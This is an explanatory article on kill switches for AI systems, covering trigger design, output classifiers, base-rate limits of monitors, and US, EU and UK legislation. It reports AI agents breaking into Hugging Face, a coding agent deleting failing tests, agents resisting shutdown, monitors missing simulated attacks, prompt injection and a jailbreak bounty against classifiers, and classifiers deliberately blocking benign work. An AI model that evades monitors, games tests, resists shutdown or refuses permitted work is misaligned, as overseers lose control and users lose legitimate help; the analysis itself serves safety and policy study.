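# Kill switches that act on what an AI system says, represents or understands: design, triggers and evidence

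## What a kill switch is, and how one can act on ideas or outputs

A kill switch is a mechanism that halts a running system when a person or a program activates it, such as the emergency stop button on a factory press or conveyor belt. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also have physical kill switches, which cut the power to the computers they run on. Other kill switches work through content. They may monitor what the system writes, check its internal computation for particular ideas, send it a message telling it to halt, or shape its preferences so that it lets people shut it down. "Conceptual kill switch" is a descriptive label for those that work through content, not an established term.

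### The emergency stop on a machine

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, defines an emergency stop as a function that is meant to avert or reduce a hazard and is started by a single human action. The stop must always be available and must override the machine's other operations without impairing protective functions such as the release of a trapped person. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. The design must also let a person press the button without first having to consider the consequences. The standard treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, never as a replacement for them.

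The button works because it sits outside the process. Its circuit cuts the motor in the same way whether the press is stamping car doors or crushing someone's hand, and it doesn't rely on the rest of the press to respond. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that the ability to halt a process belongs to its surroundings, not to the process itself.

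A stop can be triggered by the absence of a signal. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically when it receives a stop signal, when the driver loses control, when a safety-related part develops a fault, or when an expected validation signal fails to arrive in time. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests the same arrangement for data-centre chips, which would stop working unless they received a message from the authorities every minute.

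The legal scholar Perez (2026) shows in *The Law of Stop* that even a plain stop button can fail in two opposite ways. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. This was a missed stop, in which a system keeps running when it should be stopped. The reverse is a false stop, in which someone halts the escalator for no reason and the jolt may injure the people on it.

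### Trigger, stop signal and stop action

Most of the AI systems that people now want to be able to stop are built around a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text one fragment at a time. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code runner. For example, the language model reads a web page and writes the next action as text. An ordinary program carries out that action and feeds the result back to the model, which then writes the next action.

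Suppose a user tells an agent to collect every name, email address and phone number on a university department's website, and the agent has begun copying the staff list into a file. A kill switch for this case has three parts. The trigger is the condition that must hold before anything stops, in this case that the agent is gathering personal details in bulk. The stop signal carries the decision to the system or to the machinery that runs it. It might be a flag that a monitoring program sends to the program around the model, or a sentence on the staff page. The stop action is what happens next, such as the surrounding program refusing to carry out the next click and ending the session, or the model writing that it is abandoning the task.

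When the signal goes to the model itself, the outcome also depends on whether the model complies, which is not a factor with a press.

Each part can fail while the others work. The monitor may misclassify the staff list as a product catalogue, so the trigger never fires. The flag may arrive after the agent has sent the file. Or the session may end on time while a second agent continues down the same list. Perez considers this last difficulty typical of agents, because many parties share control over them and a stop at one point can leave the activity running at another.

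### Where a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for policymakers from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts AI kill switches by the level at which someone intervenes, from hardware up to software. Each level has an owner who is technically able to carry out the stop and need not be the company that developed the model. The table below also sorts kill switches by level but divides the software end more finely. Its last four rows are the conceptual kill switches.

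| Where the stop acts | What halts the harvesting agent | Who can use it | Conceptual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Someone disconnects a chip or a whole data centre | The owner of the hardware | No |
| The servers that run the model | The provider ends the process or revokes the agent's credentials | The company that runs the model | No |
| The text it produces | A program reads the text and withholds the next action | The company that runs the model or the agent | Yes |
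| Its activations | A detector finds the harmful activity inside the network, and the computation breaks off | Whoever holds the model | Yes |
| The messages it reads | A notice on the page, or a message from an operator, tells the agent to stop | Anyone who controls something the agent reads | Yes |
| Its preferences | The model stops when told to, because training has disposed it to | The developer who trains the model | Yes |

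Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input, and they change with every piece of text. Training sets the network's weights, which are stored numbers that stay fixed while the model runs. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse certain requests or accept shutdown, and anyone with a copy of the weights can use it to weaken those behaviours.

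A real switch may combine several rows. For example, a monitor may read the agent's text, and the provider may then end the process on its servers. The stop action is ordinary, but the switch is still conceptual because its trigger depends on what the text means.

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation tells Hall that physically cutting off a single installation is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks doing so globally is almost impossible, and even a local cutoff requires someone who knows where the system is running and has the right to touch it. Unplugging a system also stops its legitimate work along with any harmful work. Often, only the content of what an agent is doing distinguishes harvesting a staff list from legitimately updating it.

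*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system, so that the agent cannot tamper with them. A filter on the agent's text can meet this recommendation, and a stop that disrupts activations can largely do so, since it needs no decision by the model. A message or a trained preference cannot, because it depends on the model's own processing to produce a halt. Switches of this kind therefore lack the independence from the model that makes the red button dependable. The case for them rests on situations in which nobody can reach the system any other way, or in which the system might otherwise work against the button.

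### Neighbouring terms, and three things a kill switch is not

The phrase "kill switch" has covered both physical and conceptual designs for at least a decade. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over?* (2016) applied it to work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on preventing machines from learning to override human input, which involves no hardware. By contrast, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the "Agent Kill Switch" Salesforce's MuleSoft developed targets the resources an agent needs to operate.

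The closest established term is "tripwire". The wiki entry *Tripwire*, on the AI risk forum LessWrong, defines it as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (goals at odds with those the developers intended) in an advanced AI and shuts it down automatically. Some proposed tripwires are triggered by what the system understands. Eric Zhang's forum post *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* describes a hypothetical AI that shuts itself down once it can solve a set problem. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, with people removing the barriers to shutdown only after the AI has completed tasks for them. If such an AI gained access to its own off-button, it would press the button, which would also warn its developers of what it had become able to do.

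Halting a task differs from refusing it at the outset. A model with safety training often declines a harmful request before it has done anything, which leaves no activity to halt. Suppose a model receives 100 harvesting tasks, refuses 60 and starts the other 40, and a stop message halts 30 of those. The switch worked in 75 per cent of the cases that tested it. Counting the refusals as well would give 90 per cent, even though they resulted from the safety training. Lee and colleagues therefore record refusals separately in KILLBENCH, their benchmark for stop messages.

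A defence that makes an agent worse at its task but leaves it running is not a halt either. Lee and colleagues put two earlier systems in this class: MANTIS, which confronts an attacking agent with decoys, and WebCloak, which obscures a web page's structure from automated readers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the United States Congress, covers more than halts. Hall reports that it would require developers to be able to throttle their systems as well as suspend them or shut them down.

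Finally, a kill switch in the sense used here differs from the "Off Switch" proposed for AI development as a whole. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses that term for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development across the world, and "Halt" for the moratorium that would follow. A kill switch acts on a system in operation and could exist without any agreement between states.

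### Internal and external switches

Lee and colleagues divide AI kill switches by the access they require. An internal switch changes the agent's weights, standing instructions or training, or the software that runs it, so only someone with privileged access can install one. An external switch acts only through the agent's surroundings, such as web pages and the results its tools return, and anyone who controls part of those surroundings can try it. The division is not always clear, because Lee and colleagues count the software that runs the model as internal but list shutdown by the provider among the possible external switches. The simplest rule is to call a switch internal if it requires access to the model or the systems running it, and external if it requires access only to what the agent reads.

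An incident in July 2026 shows why a defender might need an external kill switch. About 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A defender in that position has no access to the intruder's weights, servers or power supply. It can control only its own systems and what the agents inside them see.

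An external message is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as text in the same input, and it can treat a sentence on a web page as an instruction. Prompt injection is the practice of placing such sentences in material that a model will read, and attackers use it to make an agent serve their own purposes. A website owner can use the same method to tell a harmful agent to halt. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that developers are trying to make agents ignore instructions from web pages, and that a stop message has to survive those defences too.

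### What a conceptual kill switch has to do

Six requirements follow from the definitions and from the ways in which stops go wrong.

1. It must recognise the condition. A monitor has to tell the harvest of a staff list from a search for one colleague's number, and it has to do so every time. Anthropic's automated monitoring for its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell well short of that in the company's own tests. Of 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose, Axios reports, half escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only 8 reliably every time.

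2. It must reach the system. A notice on a page that the agent never opens stops nothing. Feldgoise and colleagues add the organisational side: somebody must work out where the incident originates, who owns a suitable means of stopping it, and how to contact them. Perez used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible, informational harms mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority for it, while agents mostly lacked the technical means.

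3. It must halt the system before the harm. An agent that stops halfway through the staff list has still copied half of it. For actions already taken, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing the effects where necessary, as well as for stopping the agent.

4. It must spare legitimate work. This is selectivity: how far a switch halts harmful activity and leaves the rest alone. In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez relates. Full access returned on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to block the particular misuse the government had pointed to.

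5. It must hold up against someone who wants it to fail. Emergency stops guard against accidents, and a conveyor belt has no interest in running on. Behind a harmful agent there may be a person who has prepared it to disregard interruptions. The agent may itself resist, if shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task.

6. People must be able to test it. An engineer can press a red button during an inspection and watch the machine stop. A language model may respond differently to the same message in another context, so a single success proves little, and a test has to yield a rate over many runs, including runs with harmless tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that legal demands for AI kill switches are unenforceable until somebody has measured when such switches work.

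## How the triggering condition is defined

A kill switch needs a condition that a person or program can check, so that the system stops when the condition holds and keeps running otherwise. The condition can be a person's command, a measured event such as a death or a break-in, a judgement about what a text means, the absence of an expected all-clear, or the system's own decision to stop. These triggers fire at different moments and fail in different ways. Legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have tried to write some of these triggers into law, and have mostly had to choose between a condition that is met early and one that is clear.

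### Five kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a command from someone with the authority to stop the system, for any reason they consider good enough. An operator watching the agent that harvests a university's staff list could halt it on suspicion, before it copies any names, and nobody would have to define "harvesting" beforehand. But an agent may take dozens of actions while its supervisor reads the log of the first, and a supervisor who doesn't understand the log has no reason to stop the agent. A command can also rest on a condition that nobody can apply, as when the government's June 2026 order to Anthropic depended on users' nationality.

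When the trigger is a measured event, the people who set the limit decide beforehand when the switch should act, and whoever keeps the count decides in practice when the system has crossed the limit. Deaths and financial losses are the clearest examples, but they register late, because the harm has to occur and someone has to trace it to the AI system before the count can rise. A break-in can provide an earlier measure, since a program can detect within moments that an agent has connected to a computer outside its permitted list. But such a connection is a weaker sign of harm than a loss, and it may turn out to be a routine software update. Any limit also excludes events just short of it, so a switch set to act at ten deaths would not act at nine.

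A judgement about content concerns what a text means or what it would help someone do, such as make a nerve agent. Usually a classifier scores the text and fires when the score passes a threshold chosen by its developers. It can fire while the model is still writing, before anyone has read the answer. Judging whether a text helps is difficult because that depends on the reader and the purpose as well as on the words. A page on how hospitals treat nerve-agent poisoning and a history of the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway share much of their vocabulary with a dangerous text. Developers therefore have to write a policy that settles such borderline cases, which the classifier learns to approximate. A lower threshold stops more dangerous texts but also more medical ones.

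A dead man's switch triggers when an expected signal doesn't arrive. The name comes from the railways, where a train brakes if the driver lets go of a handle or pedal. In computing, a supervisor (a person or a program) sends a message at fixed intervals confirming that all is well, and the system halts once a message is overdue. Nitzberg's proposal for data-centre chips works this way.

If the connection fails, an ordinary kill switch never receives the stop signal (a missed stop), while a dead man's switch halts the system even if nothing else is wrong (a false stop). How often false stops happen depends on the interval between messages and on how many missing messages the designer tolerates. Suppose the network loses one message in 10,000. With a message every minute, or 1,440 a day, a switch that fires on the first missing message halts a healthy system about once a week. If the switch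 waits for three missing messages in a row, and each loss is independent of the others, a false stop happens about once in two million years. But losses are rarely independent, because a network failure tends to block many messages together. Waiting for three missing messages also lets the system run for up to three minutes without supervision.

A dead man's switch detects the loss of supervision, which may come well before any harm or long after it. If a program sends the all-clear without checking what the agent does, the agent can copy the entire staff list while the messages arrive on time. Designers can avoid this by making the all-clear depend on a judgement about content. The program around the model then carries out each action only after a monitor has approved it, so the agent halts if the monitor crashes or is overloaded.

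The system may also decide for itself whether to stop. The harvesting agent might recognise that it is collecting personal details in bulk and abandon the task, or a developer might build in a rule such as Zhang's capability tripwire. No other trigger can fire earlier, because the model can decide before it has written anything for an observer to read. This trigger is also the least reliable. A model that has mistaken the staff list for a product catalogue will probably make the same mistake when it considers whether to stop, and so carry on. A misleading passage on a web page may cause it to abandon legitimate work. A system whose goals conflict with shutdown also has a reason to continue, a problem that Goldstein's shutdown-seeking AI is meant to avoid.

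### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* combines several of these triggers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

A company falls under the bill if it operates a covered system or a product that incorporates one, offers that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, took at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered system is one whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. TechTarget expects the revenue condition to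 limit the bill largely to major AI developers and systems builders. Read literally, that condition could also exclude a model in its first year on sale, because it earned nothing the year before, unless regulators count a developer's successive models as one technology.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference (the running of a model on new input), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The government could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

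- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system behaves in a way that a developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

The Secretary of Homeland Security can give the order, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred", and the order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The company carries out the order. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the bill would not give the department direct access to developers'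 servers or a universal switch.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company that corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it has not violated the law, which might excuse a company whose kill switch failed when it was needed.

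### Why the harm threshold fires late

Suppose a group of agents causes $5 million of damage a day by draining bank accounts. The losses would reach the $100 million threshold on the twentieth day, if investigators could add them up as they occurred and trace them all to the same system. The company would then have up to 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, during which the agents could cause another $75 million of damage. The bill doesn't prevent the company from acting sooner, and a responsible one would. But until the losses reached the threshold, the government could compel the company to act only if one of the other three kinds of incident had occurred.

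The bill does contain an earlier condition. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must consider a graduated framework that applies once there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident. Under it, a company might first slow the system, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an older version. But the Secretary does not have to adopt the framework, and the emergency power still applies only after an incident has happened.

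The threshold is also ambiguous about misuse, because it refers to conduct "unintended by a developer or operator". For example, a criminal operating an agent could direct it to attack a hospital's computers, killing twelve patients. The criminal would have intended the attack, but the developer would not. If the wording requires only that one of them did not intend the conduct, the incident is covered. If it requires that neither intended it, the deaths fall outside the harm clause.

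### Why "loss of control" needs interpretation

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It lists four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context", altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

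None of these requires anybody to have suffered harm, so this condition can be met much earlier than the threshold of deaths or damage. It is hard to decide whether it has been met, because officials can observe what a system did but have to infer its goal. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. One official could conclude that the agent pursued a goal nobody intended, and another that it pursued the intended goal badly. The definition also sets no minimum severity. An agent that changes a settings file to skip a confirmation prompt has altered an operational rule without authorisation, whether it did so to save a second or to prepare an intrusion.

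On a broad reading, large developers would have loss-of-control scenarios all the time, and the requirement that action be proportionate would be the main limit on the government. A narrow reading would require proof of a goal, and the system might do its damage before investigators had that proof. The clause on concealed intentions makes this problem worse, because evidence of an intention has to come from what the system writes or from its activations. Triggers like these would make the bill's switch a conceptual one.

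All four kinds of incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke failures in a controlled environment). DW points out that the mechanism would therefore not stop a product in testing, such as the OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. A lawyer could argue that agents which have escaped a controlled environment are no longer being tested, but the bill doesn't define "structured testing". An unreleased model with no customers also may not meet the conditions on outside access and revenue, so the incident that built support for the bill might not have triggered the mechanism.

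The bill leaves much of the rest to rulemaking. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering factors such as the burden on small businesses, national security and how developers release their weights. The Secretary would issue the rules on shutdown capability on the same timetable, after considering whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA would publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. The bill does not require similar updates to the definitions of "covered incident" or "loss of control". Officials would have to interpret those terms case by case, probably during an emergency, and courts would review their interpretations afterwards.

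### Other laws and proposals

The measures below differ mainly in whether an official, a company or the user decides when the system should stop.

| Measure | Condition for stopping | Who decides | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced July 23, 2026; no vote scheduled |
| Frontier Act, US House | A company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced July 2026; no vote scheduled |
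| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The company's own judgement | The developer | Blocked on September 16, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14, European Union | The overseer's own judgement | The person overseeing the system | In law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, United Kingdom | A dire emergency | The government | Rejected by the government |

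The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues, comes closest to a trigger that fires before harm occurs. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development. This power could be used earlier than an order to switch off a deployed model, but the secretary would have to predict a catastrophe rather than establish that one had happened. To keep the advantage of an early trigger, the secretary would have to act before the evidence was firm, which would sometimes halt harmless work.

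Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act avoids defining a trigger by letting developers decide when to shut a system down. A developer can act as early as it likes, but it loses revenue when it does. In Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy argues that people must keep the ability to shut down a system that becomes uncontrollable. He asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

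The European Union has gone furthest in law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article does not specify any event that requires someone to press the button. It relies on a person who understands the system's limits and stays aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other European safety laws already regulate, and December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems.

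In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May 2026 that would have let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Computer Weekly reports that several other MPs supported it, as did the head of the campaign group Control AI, who argued that a country unable to shut down a threatening model is not sovereign over AI. The government rejected the amendment, which would have given ministers the broadest stop action of any measure in the table. Its trigger, "emergency", is at least as open to interpretation as "loss of control".

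Another American proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would look at the content of what agents do. According to WLRN, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the act on September 9, and it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking agents, monitoring their actions and deciding whether those actions fall within accepted uses.

None of the American bills is likely to pass soon. WLRN notes that the House had only the week of September 14 to act before a break lasting until after the midterm elections. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that members of Congress from both parties told the Associated Press that nothing would advance. Senator Mark Warner told the agency, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

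### The arguments for and against

Rep. Ted Lieu argues for the AI Kill Switch Act on the grounds that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies therefore need the means to stop it and the government needs clear authority to order a stop. In his office's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the requirement to brakes, which let cars go fast. The announcement also emphasises the duty to report incidents and preserve records, which would let people learn from failures. Some support comes from the industry. Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that society might want to pass rules on mandatory kill switches.

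Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough. He told Reason that it is "very unlikely" to provide an immediate answer to cyber intrusions and more likely to cause problems nobody can anticipate. He also warned of a "false baseline of safety", where companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing to exceed it.

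His point about speed holds well against the emergency order, which has to wait for an incident, a consultation between departments and a formal determination. It is weaker against the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, because a company can use that capability without waiting for the government. The false baseline is a prediction, but the text of the bill gives it some support. A company could comply with a switch that works in principle, since the bill sets no standard for how often a monitor must catch incidents or how often it may raise false alarms.

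Others object to who would control the switch. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it "the catch" that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The bill's safeguards are proportionality, a report to Congress and judicial review, but these mostly apply after the system has been stopped, and a vague trigger gives a court little basis for reviewing the decision. DW raises the opposite concern, that the law would still depend on private companies' cooperation.

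In the Arizona Daily Star, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, questions whether stopping one company's model would halt an agent. He explains that the program around the model, which engineers call the harness, can switch to another company's model when the first becomes unavailable. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That is true if nobody knows where the harness is running, but an agent whose harness runs on a company's own servers is much easier to halt. In both cases, the model's identity is a poor basis for a trigger when the agent can continue with a different model.

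### When harmful sessions are rare

Even a well-defined trigger can produce mostly false stops. Suppose a company handles a million sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its trigger catches 95 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly fires on 0.1 per cent of the rest. On an average day, the trigger would stop about 1,000 harmless sessions and 9 or 10 harmful ones.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
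|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| Trigger does not fire | 0.5 | 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |

The company makes about 1,000 false stops for 9 or 10 correct ones. Fewer than one stop in a hundred is justified, although the trigger is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless sessions. The cause is the base rate, the share of sessions that are harmful to begin with. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of harmful sessions caught and *f* the share of harmless sessions wrongly stopped, then

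share of stops that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.00001, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.001, this comes to 0.94 per cent.

Catching all 10 harmful sessions would raise the share of correct stops only to 0.99 per cent. A much higher share requires fewer false stops. For half of all stops to be correct, the trigger could wrongly fire on no more than about one harmless session in 105,000, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the example.

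The company can also apply the trigger to a narrower group of sessions. Suppose an earlier check has picked out 1,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The same trigger would then correctly stop 95 harmful sessions and, on average, wrongly stop about one harmless session. This assumes that the trigger's error rates stay the same in the new group. They may not, because the harmless sessions that the first check picks out probably resemble the harmful ones more closely than ordinary sessions do.

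The harm from a false stop depends on what it stops. Ending one session inconveniences one user, who may start again. If every trip shut down the whole model, the company in the example would have a false shutdown every 86 seconds on average. An automatic trigger with this many false alarms can therefore control only narrow stops, such as ending a session or suspending an account. A full shutdown needs stronger evidence, such as a series of connected alerts that a person has examined.

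If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the roughly 1,010 daily alerts, the work would take 84 hours a day, enough to occupy eleven people on eight-hour shifts. If they dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and confirmed 90 per cent of the real cases, the company would make about 10 false stops a day instead of 1,000, and between 8 and 9 correct ones. Nearly half its stops would be justified. But it would miss one or two harmful sessions a day, compared with one every other day under the automatic halt. These accuracy rates are assumptions, and accuracy may fall over time because reviewers see about a hundred false alarms for every real case and may get used to dismissing alerts.

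Review also takes time. If the session continues while the alert waits, an agent may finish copying the staff list before anyone looks at it. If the session pauses, the company still interrupts about 1,000 harmless users a day, though most only for minutes. The company could instead let the agent go on reading and planning but hold back actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a file or making a payment. It must then decide what happens if no reviewer responds. Releasing the action by default leads to missed stops when the team is overloaded, while holding it until someone approves makes the review a dead man's switch, with false stops whenever the reviewers fall behind.

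## Stopping a system by reading its outputs

A second program can read what a model writes and stop the model mid-sentence as soon as the text looks dangerous. Anthropic runs such programs on its public models and has published the design and test results of two generations of them. Outside attackers have since tested them.

### From written rules to a cut-off

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers system is named after its "constitution", a set of written rules that sort content into permitted and forbidden categories (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production. They permit explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would tend to treat any mention of chemicals as dangerous.

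Training a classifier requires labelled examples as well as the rules. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite it in the styles attackers use. Contractors supply ordinary harmless questions so that the classifier also learns what most conversations look like.

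Anthropic then fine-tunes two language models on these examples as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message and can block it before the model answers, which amounts to a refusal. The output classifier reads the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway, so it is the kill switch in the strict sense.

A language model produces its answer in tokens, fragments of text that are often a little shorter than a word. After each token *t*, the output classifier computes a score *p*ₜ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given only the text so far. The surrounding program ends the answer at the first token where

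*p*ₜ > *θ*,

where *θ* is the threshold.

In training, each example carries one label for the whole text: *y* = 1 if it is harmful and *y* = 0 if it is not. The training penalises the distance between the label and the score at every position. A live system cannot take back a stop, however, so what matters in practice is the highest score an answer has reached at any point:

*s*ₜ = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ).

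Training on this maximum from the start is unstable because each example corrects the classifier at only one position. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the separate scores and gradually shift to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

When the classifier fires, the user may already have read part of the answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", a category and an explanation, and the developer's program can send the request to another model. If the model is working as a hosted agent, its turn ends and the session goes idle. An earlier version of the guide left developers to write a message for the user and remove the halted turn from the conversation. The label "refusal" covers both answers halted partway and requests that never got an answer, so anyone using logs to count halted answers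 would have to separate the two.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a harmful answer has five sentences, and its highest score so far is 0.02 after the first sentence, then 0.10, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.95 after the next four. A hospital's guidance on treating poisoning peaks at 0.40. The threshold determines whether the kill switch stops each text, and at what point.

| Threshold | Harmful answer | Hospital guidance |
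|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Halted in the third sentence | Halted (false stop) |
| 0.50 | Halted in the fourth sentence | Completed |
| 0.97 | Completed (missed stop) | Completed |

Besides catching more harmful answers, a lower threshold catches them sooner, which matters if the dangerous detail is in the fourth sentence.

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping false stops within three limits. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer real conversations and by at most 5 points on a collection of harmless questions that models tend to refuse. At most 5 per cent of single harmless questions could be refused.

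Anthropic chose a different balance for Claude Fable 5, the model it withdrew and restored in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately lets its cyberattack classifiers fire on requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the "safety margin". The classifiers distinguish four categories of use. Anthropic intends to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do with permission, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. It allows many low-risk uses but blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin. Any block on plainly benign work, such as debugging, is an error. Web scraping falls outside these classifiers, so the agent that harvests a university's staff list might not trigger them.

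When a classifier flags a Fable 5 user's request, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. A programmer whose harmless question is flagged therefore gets a weaker answer instead of none, which makes a wide safety margin easier to tolerate.

People can also disagree about whether a classifier failed to block something it should have blocked. The government's order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the behaviour was a borderline case. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* quotes the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who says she is the only outside expert to have read the report. She denies that it showed a bypass of the safeguards, considers the work standard defence,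 and argues that blocking it harms the people who repair software.

Anthropic says that the classifier it trained before restoring the model blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before. It also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique, and the classifier could block a new one less often.

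### How the 2025 classifiers performed

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field, so a person with no expertise could use it to get every step of a long process. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop these.

The company first tested a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the system, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the attackers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's summary uses the low end of that range, "over 3,000 hours".

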